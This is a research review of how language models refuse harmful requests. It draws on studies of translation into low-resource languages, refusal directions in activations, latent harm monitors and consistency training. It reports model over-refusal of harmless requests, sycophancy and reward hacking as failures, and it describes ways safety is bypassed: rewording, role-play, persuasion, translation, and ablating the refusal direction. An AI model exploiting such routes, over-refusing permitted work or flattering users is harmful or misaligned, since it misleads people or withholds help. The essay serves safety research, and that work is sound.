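In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto argue that something like this happens in real models. They tested three models on 572 harmful and 500 harmless prompts in each of 23 languages, using Google's translations of English originals. They grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. Ten high-resource languages each had more than 1%, seven medium-resource ones had 0.1% to 1%, and six low-resource ones (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba) had less than 0.1%.

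| Model | Harmful refused, high-resource | Harmful refused, medium-resource | Harmful refused, low-resource | Harmless refused, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.6% | 74.4% | 28.8% | 13.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.5% | 92.5% | 70.3% | 10.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5% | 69.8% | 32.5% | 5.9% |
| Average | 87.9% | 78.9% | 43.9% | 9.8% |

Some individual results are much weaker than the averages. In Amharic, Qwen refused 4.4% of harmful prompts and 5.4% of harmless ones, so its refusals there showed no sign of depending on harm. The true refusal rates may be even lower. Human reviewers checked 600 answers in low-resource languages and disagreed with the judge model on 45, including 32 that only the judge had labeled refusals.

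Aziz and colleagues then computed a single direction from the ten high-resource languages and used it to score prompts in all 23. They measured separation with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC was above 0.85 in most languages, and even the lowest values were far above chance. But harmful prompts in low-resource languages, like the Swahili prompt in the example, scored lower on average than those in high-resource languages.

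They also tested whether the direction affects refusal. In high-resource languages, removing it from the activations at a middle layer cut refusal of harmful prompts to nearly zero in Qwen and below 15% in the other two models. Adding it raised refusal in low-resource languages, though this took a larger amount than in high-resource languages.

Adding the direction to every prompt would also cause over-refusal, so the researchers trained a classifier to decide when to add it. The classifier used activations from the high-resource languages, plus 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language. The researchers added the direction to prompts the classifier labeled harmful and removed it from the rest. Average refusal of harmful prompts in the low-resource languages rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusal of harmless ones rose only from 9.9% to 12.7%.

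The remaining failures had different causes in different models. In Gemma, 93.7% of them occurred because the classifier had labeled a harmful prompt harmless. In Qwen, 67.8% occurred even though the classifier was right and the program had added the direction. Qwen's results were most striking in Amharic, where the classifier correctly labeled 83.6% of the harmful prompts, but the model still failed to refuse 52.1% of all harmful prompts after the direction had been added. In those cases, information about the prompt's harmfulness was available, but strengthening it was not enough to produce a refusal.

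### Whether the models recognized the harm

The paper's title claims more than its experiments show. The experiments are good evidence that activations in low-resource languages contain information that helps separate the two groups of prompts, so a complete lack of such information is unlikely to explain most of the failures. It is less clear that the models recognized the harm and failed to act.

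A high AUC shows that researchers can read the information out of the activations, but not that the model uses it. Even a direction that affects behavior may affect it only weakly. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo*, an exploratory report on an open model, found that directions from late in pretraining, when the model was still learning to predict text, had only modest effects on the finished model. Directions from its later training as an assistant had much stronger effects.

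The intervention experiments are better evidence that the model uses the direction when it refuses, but mostly for high-resource languages, where removing the direction stopped most refusals. In low-resource languages, adding it shows only that the direction can produce a refusal. It doesn't show that the model had already recognized the harm, because adding enough of the direction can also make a model refuse a harmless request. Over-refusal stayed low in this experiment largely because the classifier chose which prompts to modify. A useful control would add the same amount to every harmless prompt in the same language. If the model needed a much larger amount to refuse those prompts, the harmful ones were probably already closer to refusal.

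The direction may also partly track topic or style. The harmful prompts came from collections of dangerous requests and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. The two groups differ in subject and phrasing as well as harmfulness, and translation preserves many of those differences. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) showed in *False Sense of Security* that such differences can mislead classifiers. They trained classifiers on the activations of several models, using prompts from similar sources. The classifiers were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same data sets but failed almost completely on some new ones. One trained on Llama 3.1 70B's activations recognized only 0.4% of the harmful prompts in a new data set.

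Wang and colleagues then replaced the harmful content of prompts with innocent content but kept the sentence structure, for example changing a request about making a bomb into one about making bread. The classifiers labeled only 8–37% of these prompts harmless. In a follow-up with two of the data sets, rewording the same innocent requests raised that figure to 83–100%. The classifiers had evidently learned to respond to how requests were phrased as well as to whether they were harmful. They also flagged 40–80% of harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a computer process.

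Aziz and colleagues also tested their method on harmful prompts from two other benchmarks, where the best classifiers for Gemma reached balanced accuracies of 93% and 90%. But those benchmarks had no matching harmless prompts, so the researchers reused their harmless prompts from Alpaca. The harmful and harmless prompts therefore still differed in topic and style.

Alarming vocabulary alone probably doesn't explain all such results. *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) reports perfect separation between harmful prompts and harmless but aggressive-sounding ones in six versions of small models. But the two groups could still differ in topic or sentence structure. A stronger test would compare requests that differ only in the detail that makes one harmful, such as asking for help getting into a neighbor's email account versus one's own.

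Poor understanding also remains a possible explanation. The judge was told to count garbled or irrelevant answers as non-refusals, so a low refusal rate on harmless prompts doesn't show that a model answered them well. Aziz and colleagues also gave the models a general knowledge test in four of the low-resource languages. Before any intervention, scores ranged from 23.0% to 34.5%, and guessing among the four options would give 25%. The test's setup may have lowered the scores, but the scores still offer little evidence that the models understood these languages. A model might recognize that an Amharic prompt is about weapons without understanding the request.

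### Bashkir and Tajik

Research on other languages suggests that the refusal direction does not carry over equally well to all of them. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) translated the same kind of prompts into Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik and gave them to Qwen2.5 14B. The model failed to refuse 4.9% of harmful prompts in English.

| Language | Harmful prompts not refused | After adding the English direction | Separation score |
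|---|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 1% | 0.169 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 41% | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 43% | 0.065 |

The separation score compares how close each prompt is to its own group with how close it is to the other group. A score of 1 means the harmful and harmless groups are far apart, and 0 means they overlap. The two groups were much less distinct in Bashkir and Tajik than in English, which scored 0.356.

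Ivanova also computed a direction from each language and removed it while the model answered prompts in the others. Removing the Belarusian direction stopped nearly all refusals in English, but removing the Bashkir one raised the English non-refusal rate only from 4.9% to 5.9%. This makes sense if Qwen rarely refuses in Bashkir, because harmful and harmless prompts in that language would then differ little in whatever leads to refusal.

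These results are compatible with Aziz and colleagues' conclusion, though they seem to contradict it. Two groups of prompts can overlap in overall distance and still separate well along one direction, so a low separation score does not imply a low AUC. Ivanova also took the activations at layer 30 in every language, but the Bashkir direction resembled the English one most closely at about layers 35–40, and the Tajik direction at about layers 20–25. The information may therefore have been present at a different layer.

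Still, adding the English direction left over 40% of harmful prompts unrefused in both languages. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model recognizes the harm and needs only a stronger signal to refuse. The experiment used one model, and Ivanova, who was not fluent in the three languages of the translations, checked them using knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Persian. Some Bashkir prompts may have been poorly translated, which could explain part of the failure.

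### Judging harm and planning to refuse

A score that appears to measure harm might instead measure the model's inclination to refuse. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish the two in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. Chat software usually adds a few fixed markers after the user's message to show that it is the model's turn. The researchers compared activations at the last token of the user's message with those at the last of these markers before the reply.

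The informative cases were harmful requests that the model had answered and harmless ones it had refused. At the end of the user's message, the answered harmful requests resembled other harmful requests, but at the last marker they resembled other requests that the model had answered. The refused harmless requests resembled other harmless requests at the first position and other refused requests at the second. The earlier position therefore seems to reflect whether the request is harmful, and the later one seems to reflect whether the model will refuse it.

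This is a problem for the study of 23 languages, because Aziz and colleagues took their activations at the final token. Their score may partly measure how close the model is to refusing. If so, the lower scores in low-resource languages may largely reflect the lower refusal rates already found in those languages, without explaining them.

Zhao and colleagues also ran a test in which the two directions should have different effects. They added a question to each request, asking whether the request could cause harm and instructing the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request, such as how to make a cake, the model's answer was normally "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction did not. In Llama 2, the two directions were also nearly at right angles, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1, where 1 would mean the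 same direction.

The result for the refusal direction is weaker evidence than it looks, because "No" is itself a word of refusal. The direction may have pushed the model toward such words regardless of its assessment of harm. In a discussion of the test, Zhao and colleagues agreed that the direction may mainly bring out words of refusal, not a decision to decline. The result for the harmfulness direction is stronger evidence, because that direction made the model output "Certainly" in this test but refuse ordinary harmless requests. A general push toward yes or no cannot explain both. The harmfulness direction also varied more between kinds of risk than the refusal direction did, so it may contain some information about topic.

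### Testing the signal on reworded prompts

If models often recognize harm in a reworded prompt and answer anyway, a score that measures recognition should catch harmful prompts they fail to refuse. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) tested this on 15 open models with up to 32 billion parameters.

They first checked what each score measures by looking at prompts on which two models disagreed. Take the prompts that exactly one of models *A* and *B* refused. Let *π*(*A*) be the probability that *A*'s score is higher for a prompt *A* refused than for one it answered, and define *π*(*B*) in the same way. The statistic is

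*Π* = *π*(*A*) + *π*(*B*) − 1.

If both models gave every prompt the same score, the score would predict *B*'s refusals as badly as it predicted *A*'s well, and *Π* would be 0. If each model's score followed that model's decisions, *Π* would be positive. For the score that Zhao and colleagues developed, *Π* was 0.04 at the end of the user's message and 0.23 just before the reply. The model's probability of starting its reply with a refusal gave 0.45. These results confirm that the score at the earlier position mostly reflects the request, while the score at the later position mostly reflects what the model is about to do.

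The difference also depends on the layer. When measured just before the reply, the score began to follow the model's decision about 40–50% of the way through the network. Aziz and colleagues used layers about halfway through Qwen and Gemma, but only about a third of the way through Llama. The concern that their score reflects a plan to refuse is therefore probably greater for Qwen and Gemma.

Mishra and colleagues then used 1,712 harmful and 536 harmless prompts, all reworded to give a misleading impression. The models typically refused 32% of the harmful prompts and 4.5% of the harmless ones. To make the comparison fair, they set each score's threshold so that it flagged as many harmless prompts as the model had refused.

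| Method | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|
| The model's own refusals | 32% |
| Score at the end of the user's message | 23% |
| Score just before the reply | 44% |

The score that best reflects a judgment of harm caught fewer harmful prompts than the models refused. With more training data, it caught 24%, the same share as a classifier that used only the frequencies of words and short phrases. In these models, the signal of harm also depends on wording, so many failures on reworded prompts may begin when the models don't recognize the harm.

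The score taken just before the reply did better, but it mostly reflects the model's tendency to refuse. Part of its advantage also came from the study's method of labeling refusals, which searched for set phrases. Of 135 answers that this method had counted as help, an outside model classified only 13 as harmful help. It classified most of the others as partial or sanitized answers, or as refusals that used different phrases.

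The kind of rewording mattered too. The models refused 64.8% of harmful requests with slang, misspellings and similar changes, and most scores taken at the end of the message flagged fewer than that. The models refused only 4.7% of requests with a persuasive argument attached, and most scores flagged more, up to 26%. The idea that models detect harm but don't refuse therefore looks more plausible for persuasion than for simple rewording. *HARC* (2026) also found that internal patterns differed between kinds of altered prompt. The harmfulness signal was weaker in some, the refusal signal in others, and both in the rest.

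Comparing false alarms also helps explain why some earlier results looked more favorable. When Mishra and colleagues set the threshold using ordinary harmless prompts, one classifier flagged 72% of the persuasive harmful requests that the models had answered, but also 35% of the reworded harmless prompts. The 72% alone would look like strong evidence that the models had recognized the harm.

One harmless request for synonyms of "happy" contained the word "murder". Llama 3 8B answered it, although the word caused its score at the end of the message to wrongly flag the request. Gemma 3 12B mistakenly refused the request, and its score just before the reply also flagged it.

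The study tested only fairly simple ways of reading activations, and only at two positions, so it could have missed a judgment of harm spread over several positions.

### Refusal triggers

The most direct evidence that models can learn the wrong cues for refusing comes from experiments that create such cues. A harmful training prompt also contains harmless material, and training a model to refuse the whole prompt may teach it to refuse the harmless material too. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, call these harmless cues "refusal triggers".

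Researchers isolated the harmless parts of training prompts by having GPT-4o remove the harmful intent. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became a request about opening one legally to retrieve documents. GPT-4o then wrote three more versions of each prompt. One was a close paraphrase, and the other two left out progressively more of the original content.

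Xue and colleagues started with a version of Llama 3 8B that had most of its refusals removed, and trained it to refuse the original harmful prompts. The table shows how often it refused the harmless versions after training on refusals alone, and after training with refusals weighted at 20% and ordinary helpful answers at 80%.

| Harmless version | Before training | Refusals alone | Refusals and helpful answers |
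|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful intent removed | 3.6% | 100.0% | 71.4% |
| Close paraphrase | 3.2% | 100.0% | 70.6% |
| One element may be missing | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| Several elements may be missing | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

The results from training only on refusals are not very informative, because a model trained this way may learn to refuse everything. In the mixed condition, the model refused less often as requests became less like the training prompts. But a close paraphrase made almost no difference, so the model was not matching exact words. It seems to have learned to refuse certain objects, actions or topics, such as filing cabinets and retrieving documents.

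Refusal triggers can't explain all of the over-refusal. After training on a mix of refusals and ordinary answers, the model also refused 96% of grade-school math problems, which have little in common with the harmful prompts. Xue and colleagues detected refusals by keyword, but the rate was zero before training, so the training clearly damaged the model more broadly. General instability plausibly explains some of the over-refusal.

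Changing the harmless training data gives better evidence that the triggers help cause refusals. When Xue and colleagues replaced about 22,000 ordinary examples with 248 helpful answers to prompts built from the triggers, refusal of general harmless requests fell from 57% to 21%, and refusal of the math problems fell to 1%. But the rate of unsafe compliance on one benchmark rose from 1.4% to 8.0%. The past-tense training experiment had a similar trade-off.

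These experiments show that refusal training can teach a model to respond to cues that are not themselves harmful. They do not show how much a commercial model relies on such cues, because its developers use far more varied data and may deliberately include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

### What to measure after a flip

If a flip between policy-equivalent prompts persists under repeated testing, at least one of the decisions was wrong, and something that changed between the prompts affected the outcome. The flip does not show whether the harmfulness of the request also affected the outcome, but testers can find out by making the same change to harmless requests. The table gives refusal rates for two hypothetical models.

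| | Harmful, original wording | Harmful, reworded | Harmless, original wording | Harmless, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 60% | 5% | 5% |
| Model B | 95% | 10% | 90% | 5% |

Both models change their decisions on many harmful requests when the wording changes. Model A still refuses harmful requests more often than harmless ones in either wording, by 90 percentage points in the original and 55 after rewording. Model B's refusal rates differ by only 5 points in both wordings, so its decisions depend almost entirely on the wording. This comparison works only if the harmless requests share the words and topics of the harmful ones.

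The same calculation, applied to translation, gives different diagnoses for different models. In Aziz and colleagues' study, Gemma's gap in refusal rates between harmful and harmless prompts was about 93 points in high-resource languages and 60 in low-resource ones, a pattern similar to model A's. Qwen's gap fell from 89 points in English to −1 in Amharic, where it refused harmful and harmless prompts at nearly the same rate.

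When the gap disappears, testers should check whether the model can follow harmless requests in the same form. If it can't, its failure to refuse is weak evidence of which cues it uses in familiar wording. If it can, testers can add or remove one suspected cue at a time. They can also test whether adding a clarifying sentence that doesn't contain the cue brings the refusal back. A model that mistook the prompt for a different request should refuse after the clarification, while one that depends on the missing cue should refuse only when that cue is restored.

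Internal measurements are most useful after these checks. A score computed from the model's activations would be evidence that the model recognized harm but didn't act on it if the score separated closely matched harmful and harmless requests and flagged harmful ones the model answered, without extra false alarms. Adding the direction to the activations should then restore refusal on the harmful requests at a strength that leaves the harmless ones unaffected. These tests require access to the activations, so for most commercial models only the developer can run them.

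## Training models to ignore wording

When rewording a request changes whether a model refuses it, developers can try to correct this through training. In the past-tense experiments, researchers added refusals to the training data, but the models then refused many harmless questions too. Consistency training uses the model's own responses as examples. If a model already refuses a plainly worded request, that refusal can be the training example for other wordings of the same request. *Position* (2026) treats invariance under paraphrase as one of several kinds of consistency that training should aim for, along with invariance to irrelevant facts about the user.

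### Copying the answer to the plain prompt

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tested two forms of consistency training in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. The simpler form, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), comes from earlier research on biased reasoning and works on the model's output.

1. Take a plain prompt, such as the question of whether an earthworm cut in half becomes two worms.
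2. Record the model's answer.
3. Make an altered prompt by adding something that should not matter, such as a remark that the user thinks it does.
4. Train the model to give the recorded answer to the altered prompt.

For refusals, the researchers took harmful requests from a public benchmark and altered them in several ways, such as by adding a role-play. They kept only the pairs in which the model refused the original request but answered the altered one, which left 830 to 1,330 examples per model.

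When a model is trained on its own answers, nobody has to write them, and they stay up to date with the developer's rules and the model's abilities. Outdated answers can make a model less accurate. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to resist sycophancy using answers from the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, its accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 90.3% to 66.4%. When they used its own answers instead, it scored 89.1%.

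### Copying the activations

Activation consistency training (ACT) teaches a model to process an altered prompt as it processes the plain one. To test whether this could work, Irpan and colleagues first recorded a small model's activations on a plain question, then inserted them at every layer while the model processed a version in which the user suggested a wrong answer. The model avoided the wrong answer 86% of the time, compared with 49% without the inserted activations. When they were inserted at only one layer, it avoided the wrong answer 65% of the time.

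ACT trains the model to produce those activations by itself. For a plain prompt *p* and an altered prompt *p*′, training tries to reduce the loss

*L* = average over *t* and *l* of ‖*h*(*θ*, *t*, *l*, *p*′) − sg[*h*(*θ*₀, *t*, *l*, *p*)]‖².

Here *h* is the list of activations at token *t* after layer *l*, *θ* is the model's current weights, and *θ*₀ is its weights before training. The formula compares the model in training, reading the altered prompt, with the original model, reading the plain one. The term sg ("stop gradient") means that training treats the original model's activations as a fixed target. The bars and the square mean the sum of the squared differences between the two lists. If the altered prompt gives (3, 3) and the plain one gives (2, 1), the loss at that token and layer is 1² + 2² = 5.

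The average covers all layers but only the matching tokens at the end of the two prompts. If the user's opinion comes before the earthworm question, these are the question's tokens. ACT uses no answers, so it gives the model no examples of refusals.

### Results on Gemini 2.5 Flash

Irpan and colleagues tested refusals on two sets of altered harmful prompts, ClearHarm and WildguardTest, and on two sets of harmless prompts that look harmful. The first and last rows show averages of the separate results.

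| Training | Unsafe answers, ClearHarm | Unsafe answers, WildguardTest | Unsafe answers, average | Harmless requests answered, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 57.5% | 93.8% |
| ACT | 52.2% | 24.0% | 38.1% | 88.3% |
| BCT | 2.9% | 8.4% | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| Answers from Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11.2% | 13.9% | 12.6% | 85.1% |

BCT removed most of the unsafe answers, but it also raised the share of harmless requests the model refused from about 6% to about 25%, so some of the improvement came from refusing more often in general. The model also got better at separating the harmful prompts from the harmless ones in this test, though the two groups were not matched in topic or style. Youden's *J*, here the share of harmless requests answered minus the share of harmful requests answered, rose from 0.36 before training to 0.50 after ACT and 0.70 after BCT.

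Training on answers from the previous model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, gave a *J* of about 0.72, so using the model's own answers had no clear advantage here. The older model's answers may have done so little harm because it was only one generation behind.

The over-refusal figures are rough because the two harmless sets contain only 191 prompts in total. The harmful test sets also included some kinds of alteration the model had seen in training. Irpan and colleagues did not try to limit over-refusal, and they expect that also training on helpful answers to harmless prompts would reduce it.

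The effect on sycophancy was much smaller for Gemini, which already avoided the user's wrong suggestion 86.0% of the time. BCT raised this to 89.2% and ACT to 86.7%. Gemma 3 27B started lower, at 67.8%, and rose to about 80% with either method.

### The same answer from different activations

Training can make a model answer two prompts more alike without making it process them more alike. Irpan and colleagues found this in the sycophancy tests on the small model Gemma 3 4B. BCT increased how often the model avoided wrong suggestions from 62.1% to 74.0%, and ACT increased it to 73.3%. During BCT, however, the activations for the paired prompts moved further apart. ACT kept them close together but hardly increased the probability the model gave to the recorded answers.

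A model's answers can thus be invariant even when its activations are not. The model can learn to disregard the user's opinion when it answers, while its activations still encode that the user has one.

It is less certain how far apart the activations moved. The distance in this test appears to be the ACT loss, which compares the trained model's activations on the altered prompt with the original model's activations on the plain prompt. That loss would also rise if training shifted the activations for both prompts in the same way. Measuring both prompts in the trained model would rule this out. An overall distance also includes differences that don't affect the answer.

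Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) found further evidence that ACT and BCT work differently. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, they measured how each kind of training shifted Gemma 3 4B's activations on identical prompts. ACT and two related methods shifted them in similar directions, while BCT's shift was unrelated to theirs in some parts of the network and partly opposite in the deeper layers. Blocking the shift at a middle layer removed nearly all of each method's effect, so BCT did not simply adjust the output in the final layers.

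### Scoring the model's own attempts

BCT records its target answers once, before training begins. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, argue that models trained this way tend to memorize the surface forms in the training data. In their on-policy version, the model being trained, called the student, writes a new answer to the altered prompt at every step. A frozen copy of the original model, the teacher, reads the plain prompt and scores that answer token by token. The penalty for a token is

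*δ* = log *P*(student, altered prompt) − log *P*(teacher, plain prompt),

where each *P* is the probability of that token given the prompt and the answer so far. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.8 and the teacher gives it 0.1, the penalty is log 8 ≈ 2.1, and training makes the token less likely. If both give it 0.8, the penalty is zero.

Han and colleagues compared the two versions on sycophancy in three open models. On average, the models chose the wrong option the user had suggested 15.4% of the time before training, 11.2% after BCT and 8.1% after on-policy training. The models chose the same wrong options about 5.7% of the time when nobody had suggested them, so most of the 8.1% is ordinary error. The suggestion added about 2.4 points after on-policy training, down from 9.7 before training.

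Reducing sycophancy did not always make answers more consistent. In Qwen3 8B, BCT cut the effect of the suggestion from 10.3 points to 6.6, but the share of questions that got the same answer with and without the suggestion barely changed, from 84.3% to 84.6%. On-policy training raised that share to 89.5%.

For refusals, the researchers trained a separate attacker model against each defended model, then tested it on 83 new harmful requests. The attackers succeeded on at least 94% of the requests against the original models. They succeeded on 16.9%, 12.0% and 0% against the models trained with BCT, and on 0%, 1.2% and 0% against those with on-policy training. The three BCT results average about 10%, but the paper also gives averages of 5% and 13%.

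The 0% for BCT is misleading because training badly damaged the model, gpt-oss-20b. Its score on graduate-level science questions fell from 62.6% to 3.5%, far below the 25% expected from guessing. A model in that state may be unable to give usable help with anything.

On-policy training did less damage overall, but calling the damage "minimal" seems too generous for at least one model. In refusal training, the on-policy method lowered Qwen3 8B's science score from 57.1% to 37.9% and its score on a mathematics test from 80.8% to 59.2%. BCT lowered them to 16.7% and 57.4%. The comparison may also be unfair to BCT. Han and colleagues trained with BCT on the same 100 harmful requests five to nine times, at ten times the learning rate of the on-policy version, while Irpan and colleagues used each example once.

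### Choosing a part of the network

Gautam and colleagues added two more methods that work inside the model. MLPCT matches activity in the units that process each token separately, and AttCT matches the attention weights, which set how much each token draws on the tokens before it. The table gives the share of 100 altered ClearHarm prompts that got an unsafe answer.

| Model | Before training | BCT | MLPCT | AttCT |
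|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 51% | 61% | 52% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 49% | 51% | 50% | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35% | 27% | 36% | 31% |
| Qwen3 4B | 6% | 8% | 11% | 27% |
| Qwen3 8B | 36% | 34% | 36% | 30% |

Matching attention roughly halved the unsafe answers of the two Gemma models, but it made Qwen3 4B, which had been the safest, much less safe. BCT helped none of the five models much. Irpan and colleagues, by contrast, found that BCT reduced Gemma 3 27B's unsafe answers on ClearHarm from 76.4% to 11.0%.

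The most likely explanation is that Gautam and colleagues trained more lightly. They had only 164 suitable harmful requests for Gemma 3 27B and adjusted a small set of added weights, whereas Irpan and colleagues tried several learning rates and kept the best result. Neither study shows which difference mattered. Reaching Gemini's 2.9% with another model would probably take a lot of tuning.

### Training safety classifiers on paraphrases

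Many systems also use a separate classifier, called a guard model, to check a chat model's answers. Guard models' scores also depend on wording. In one example from *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025), a guard model gave a safety score of 0.98 to the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" and 0.41 to another refusal, "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations".

Pinneri and Louizos had a language model paraphrase each answer several times, then trained guard models to give every version the same score. No person labels the answers, so the target has to come from the guard model's own scores. Using the average of those scores as the target reduced flips between safe and unsafe, but it also pushed scores upward until the guard models rated too much as safe, and accuracy on a separate benchmark fell. Fewer flips alone don't show that a guard model has improved, because a guard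 model that rates everything safe, like a chat model that refuses everything, is perfectly consistent.

Their alternative depends on how the scores are spread. Suppose five paraphrases score 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.9. The average is 0.5, on the boundary between safe and unsafe. Because most scores are low and a few are much higher, the method instead uses the value a quarter of the way up the ranking, here 0.2, and trains the guard model to treat all five as unsafe. When a few scores are unusually low, it uses the value three-quarters of the way up.

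With this target, the average flip rate fell in all six guard models, for example from 44.5% to 24.7% in the larger Llama Guard 3. Accuracy rose slightly in five of them and was almost unchanged in the sixth. The average flip rates make flips seem more common than they were, because they give equal weight to answers the model first rated unsafe, ambiguous and safe, regardless of how many were in each group. Among answers that Llama Guard had confidently rated safe, only 0.25% flipped even before training.

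The improvement did not fully extend to unfamiliar styles. Pinneri and Louizos report that the gains carried over when they rewrote answers as legal prose, pirate talk and other styles absent from training. In the larger Llama Guard, the flip rate fell from 58.3% to 37.0% for answers first rated unsafe, but rose from 6.5% to 10.0% for answers confidently rated safe. In the larger Granite Guardian, the rate for answers confidently rated safe rose from 18.9% to 26.9%.

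### Refusals that explain themselves

Consistency training changes when a model refuses, but not what it says when it refuses. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, changed the content of the refusals. They divided each refusal in a training set into a stock statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and an explanation of what is wrong with the request. They then trained models on different versions of 256 safety examples, mixed with 1,024 ordinary examples. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B then answered harmful requests and harmless requests that sound harmful, with two test sets for each kind.

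| What the training refusals contained | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Stock statement and explanation | 2% and 2% | 39% and 41% |
| "Thank you for asking!" and explanation | 2% and 4% | 44% and 46% |
| Varied statements and explanation | 2% and 2% | 55% and 55% |
| Explanation only | 2% and 6% | 71% and 60% |
| Explanation that names the requested act | 4% and 5% | 80% and 72% |

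Removing the stock statement greatly reduced over-refusal but slightly increased unsafe compliance on one of the harmful sets. The polite opening was nearly as bad as the refusal statement, although it contains no refusal, so the problem seems to come largely from starting every refusal the same way. The model can easily learn to produce a fixed opening in response to any alarming word, before it has to write anything specific to the request.

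Kim and Kim tested this more directly by adding the stock statement only to training refusals whose prompts contained a chosen word. When the word was "shoot", the share of harmless prompts containing it that the model answered fell from 88% to 72%, while the shares for the other four words mostly changed little. For "money", the share fell from 60% to 36%, but it also fell to 42% when the statement was attached to any of the other words, so little of that drop was specific to "money". With 50 prompts per word, the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

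These results may help explain BCT's over-refusal. BCT trains a model on its own refusals word for word, including any stock opening. In Irpan and colleagues' published examples, the BCT-trained model gave short, formulaic refusals, while the ACT-trained model explained more. Nobody seems to have tested whether removing the opening from BCT's target answers would reduce over-refusal while keeping the model consistent.

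### When the plain answer is wrong

Every form of consistency training assumes that the model already responds well to the plain prompt. For refusals, Irpan and colleagues used a filter to ensure this. Without it, BCT would have taught the model to answer altered versions of any harmful request that it already answered in plain wording. The filter relies on a judge to identify safe answers, so the model can be trained on the judge's mistakes.

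In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) studied what happens when the assumption fails. They trained models to misbehave and then applied seven consistency methods to them. They made the sycophantic models by training on arithmetic problems in which the user's proposed answer was always right and the model confirmed it. These models also confirmed wrong answers, having learned another shortcut that fitted the training data.

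On average, ACT then raised the rate of sycophancy by 18.8 percentage points and BCT raised it by 10.0. The ACT result is fairly solid, since sycophancy fell in only 2 of 20 runs. With BCT it fell in 7 of 20, so the average increase could be due to chance. Africa and Mani attribute the conflict with Irpan and colleagues' results to the models' starting point. An ordinary assistant usually answers a plain question honestly, but these models were already sycophantic, often even in their answers to plain questions.

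The same methods nearly always reduced reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. ACT lowered it by an average of 55.2 points and BCT by 48.5. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training strengthens faults that are already stable and weakens those that vary from prompt to prompt. Sycophantic answers followed much the same pattern each time, while reward hacking took many forms.

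The training could also weaken refusals. The average score for harmful help rose from 0.003 to 0.113 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it rose in 489 of 494 runs. Almost any further training can weaken refusals, so the consistency objective may not have been the cause.

### Context that should still count

A model trained to disregard one kind of context may also disregard others that matter. Gautam and colleagues trained Gemma 3 27B to stay calm when a user repeatedly rejected its answers. It became calmer, but its rate of unsafe answers on ClearHarm rose from 49% to 87%. They think the model had learned to keep cooperating under pressure, which is the wrong response to a harmful request.

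The calmer model's behavior also depended on the order of the text. Gautam and colleagues gave it biographical facts about figures such as Hitler and scored its answers to moral questions from 0 to 100. Training raised the average score from 52.6 to 62.5 when the facts came before the question, but lowered it from 77.8 to 48.0 when they came after.

The problem of policy-equivalence also arises with fiction. Han and colleagues' model refused a plain request for a scam script, and it also refused to write a film scene in which a scammer deceives a victim. They present the matching refusals as a success. But the best response to the film request may be to write the scene without a usable method, as with the novel about a neighbor's email. The training could not teach the model to do this because its target was the response to the plain request.

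The sycophancy experiments have a similar gap. The users in Han and colleagues' training prompts always suggested a wrong answer, sometimes claiming to have researched the question. The users in Irpan and colleagues' prompts also always preferred a wrong answer. A model could therefore do well by avoiding whatever answer the user suggests. Detecting this would require a mix of right and wrong suggestions, like the one Shapira and colleagues used.

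## What passing would show

Suppose a model refuses every harmful request in a test after consistency training, however the testers word it. The developer can conclude that the model's behavior is stable across those wordings. The developer would need more evidence to conclude that the model refuses because the requests are harmful, since several other explanations predict the same result.

### Ruling out one cue at a time

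A pass does support a limited conclusion about reasons. Let *S* be a feature of the wording, such as the word "neighbor" in a request to get into a neighbor's email account without them knowing. The argument is:

1. If the refusal had depended on *S* alone, changing *S* would have changed the decision.
2. The testers changed *S*, and the model still refused.
3. So the refusal did not depend on *S* alone.

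This argument is valid, so a critic has to dispute one of its premises. The first premise holds only if the test changes the prompt enough. Swapping "neighbor" for "next door" tests very little if the assistant reacts to both. The second premise needs repeated runs to support it, because a single refusal could be chance.

Even when both premises hold, the conclusion rules out only *S* acting alone. Suppose an assistant refuses any prompt containing "neighbor", "get into" or "without them knowing", and no others. The email request contains all three, so a tester who replaces any one of them will still get a refusal. Each time, the tester can correctly conclude that the refusal doesn't depend on that phrase alone, even though it depends only on the three phrases.

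Removing all three phrases at once would expose this assistant. Testing every combination of three cues takes seven variants, and testing every combination of ten takes 1,023. Removing every suspected cue at once avoids most of that work, but it misses any cue that nobody has thought of.

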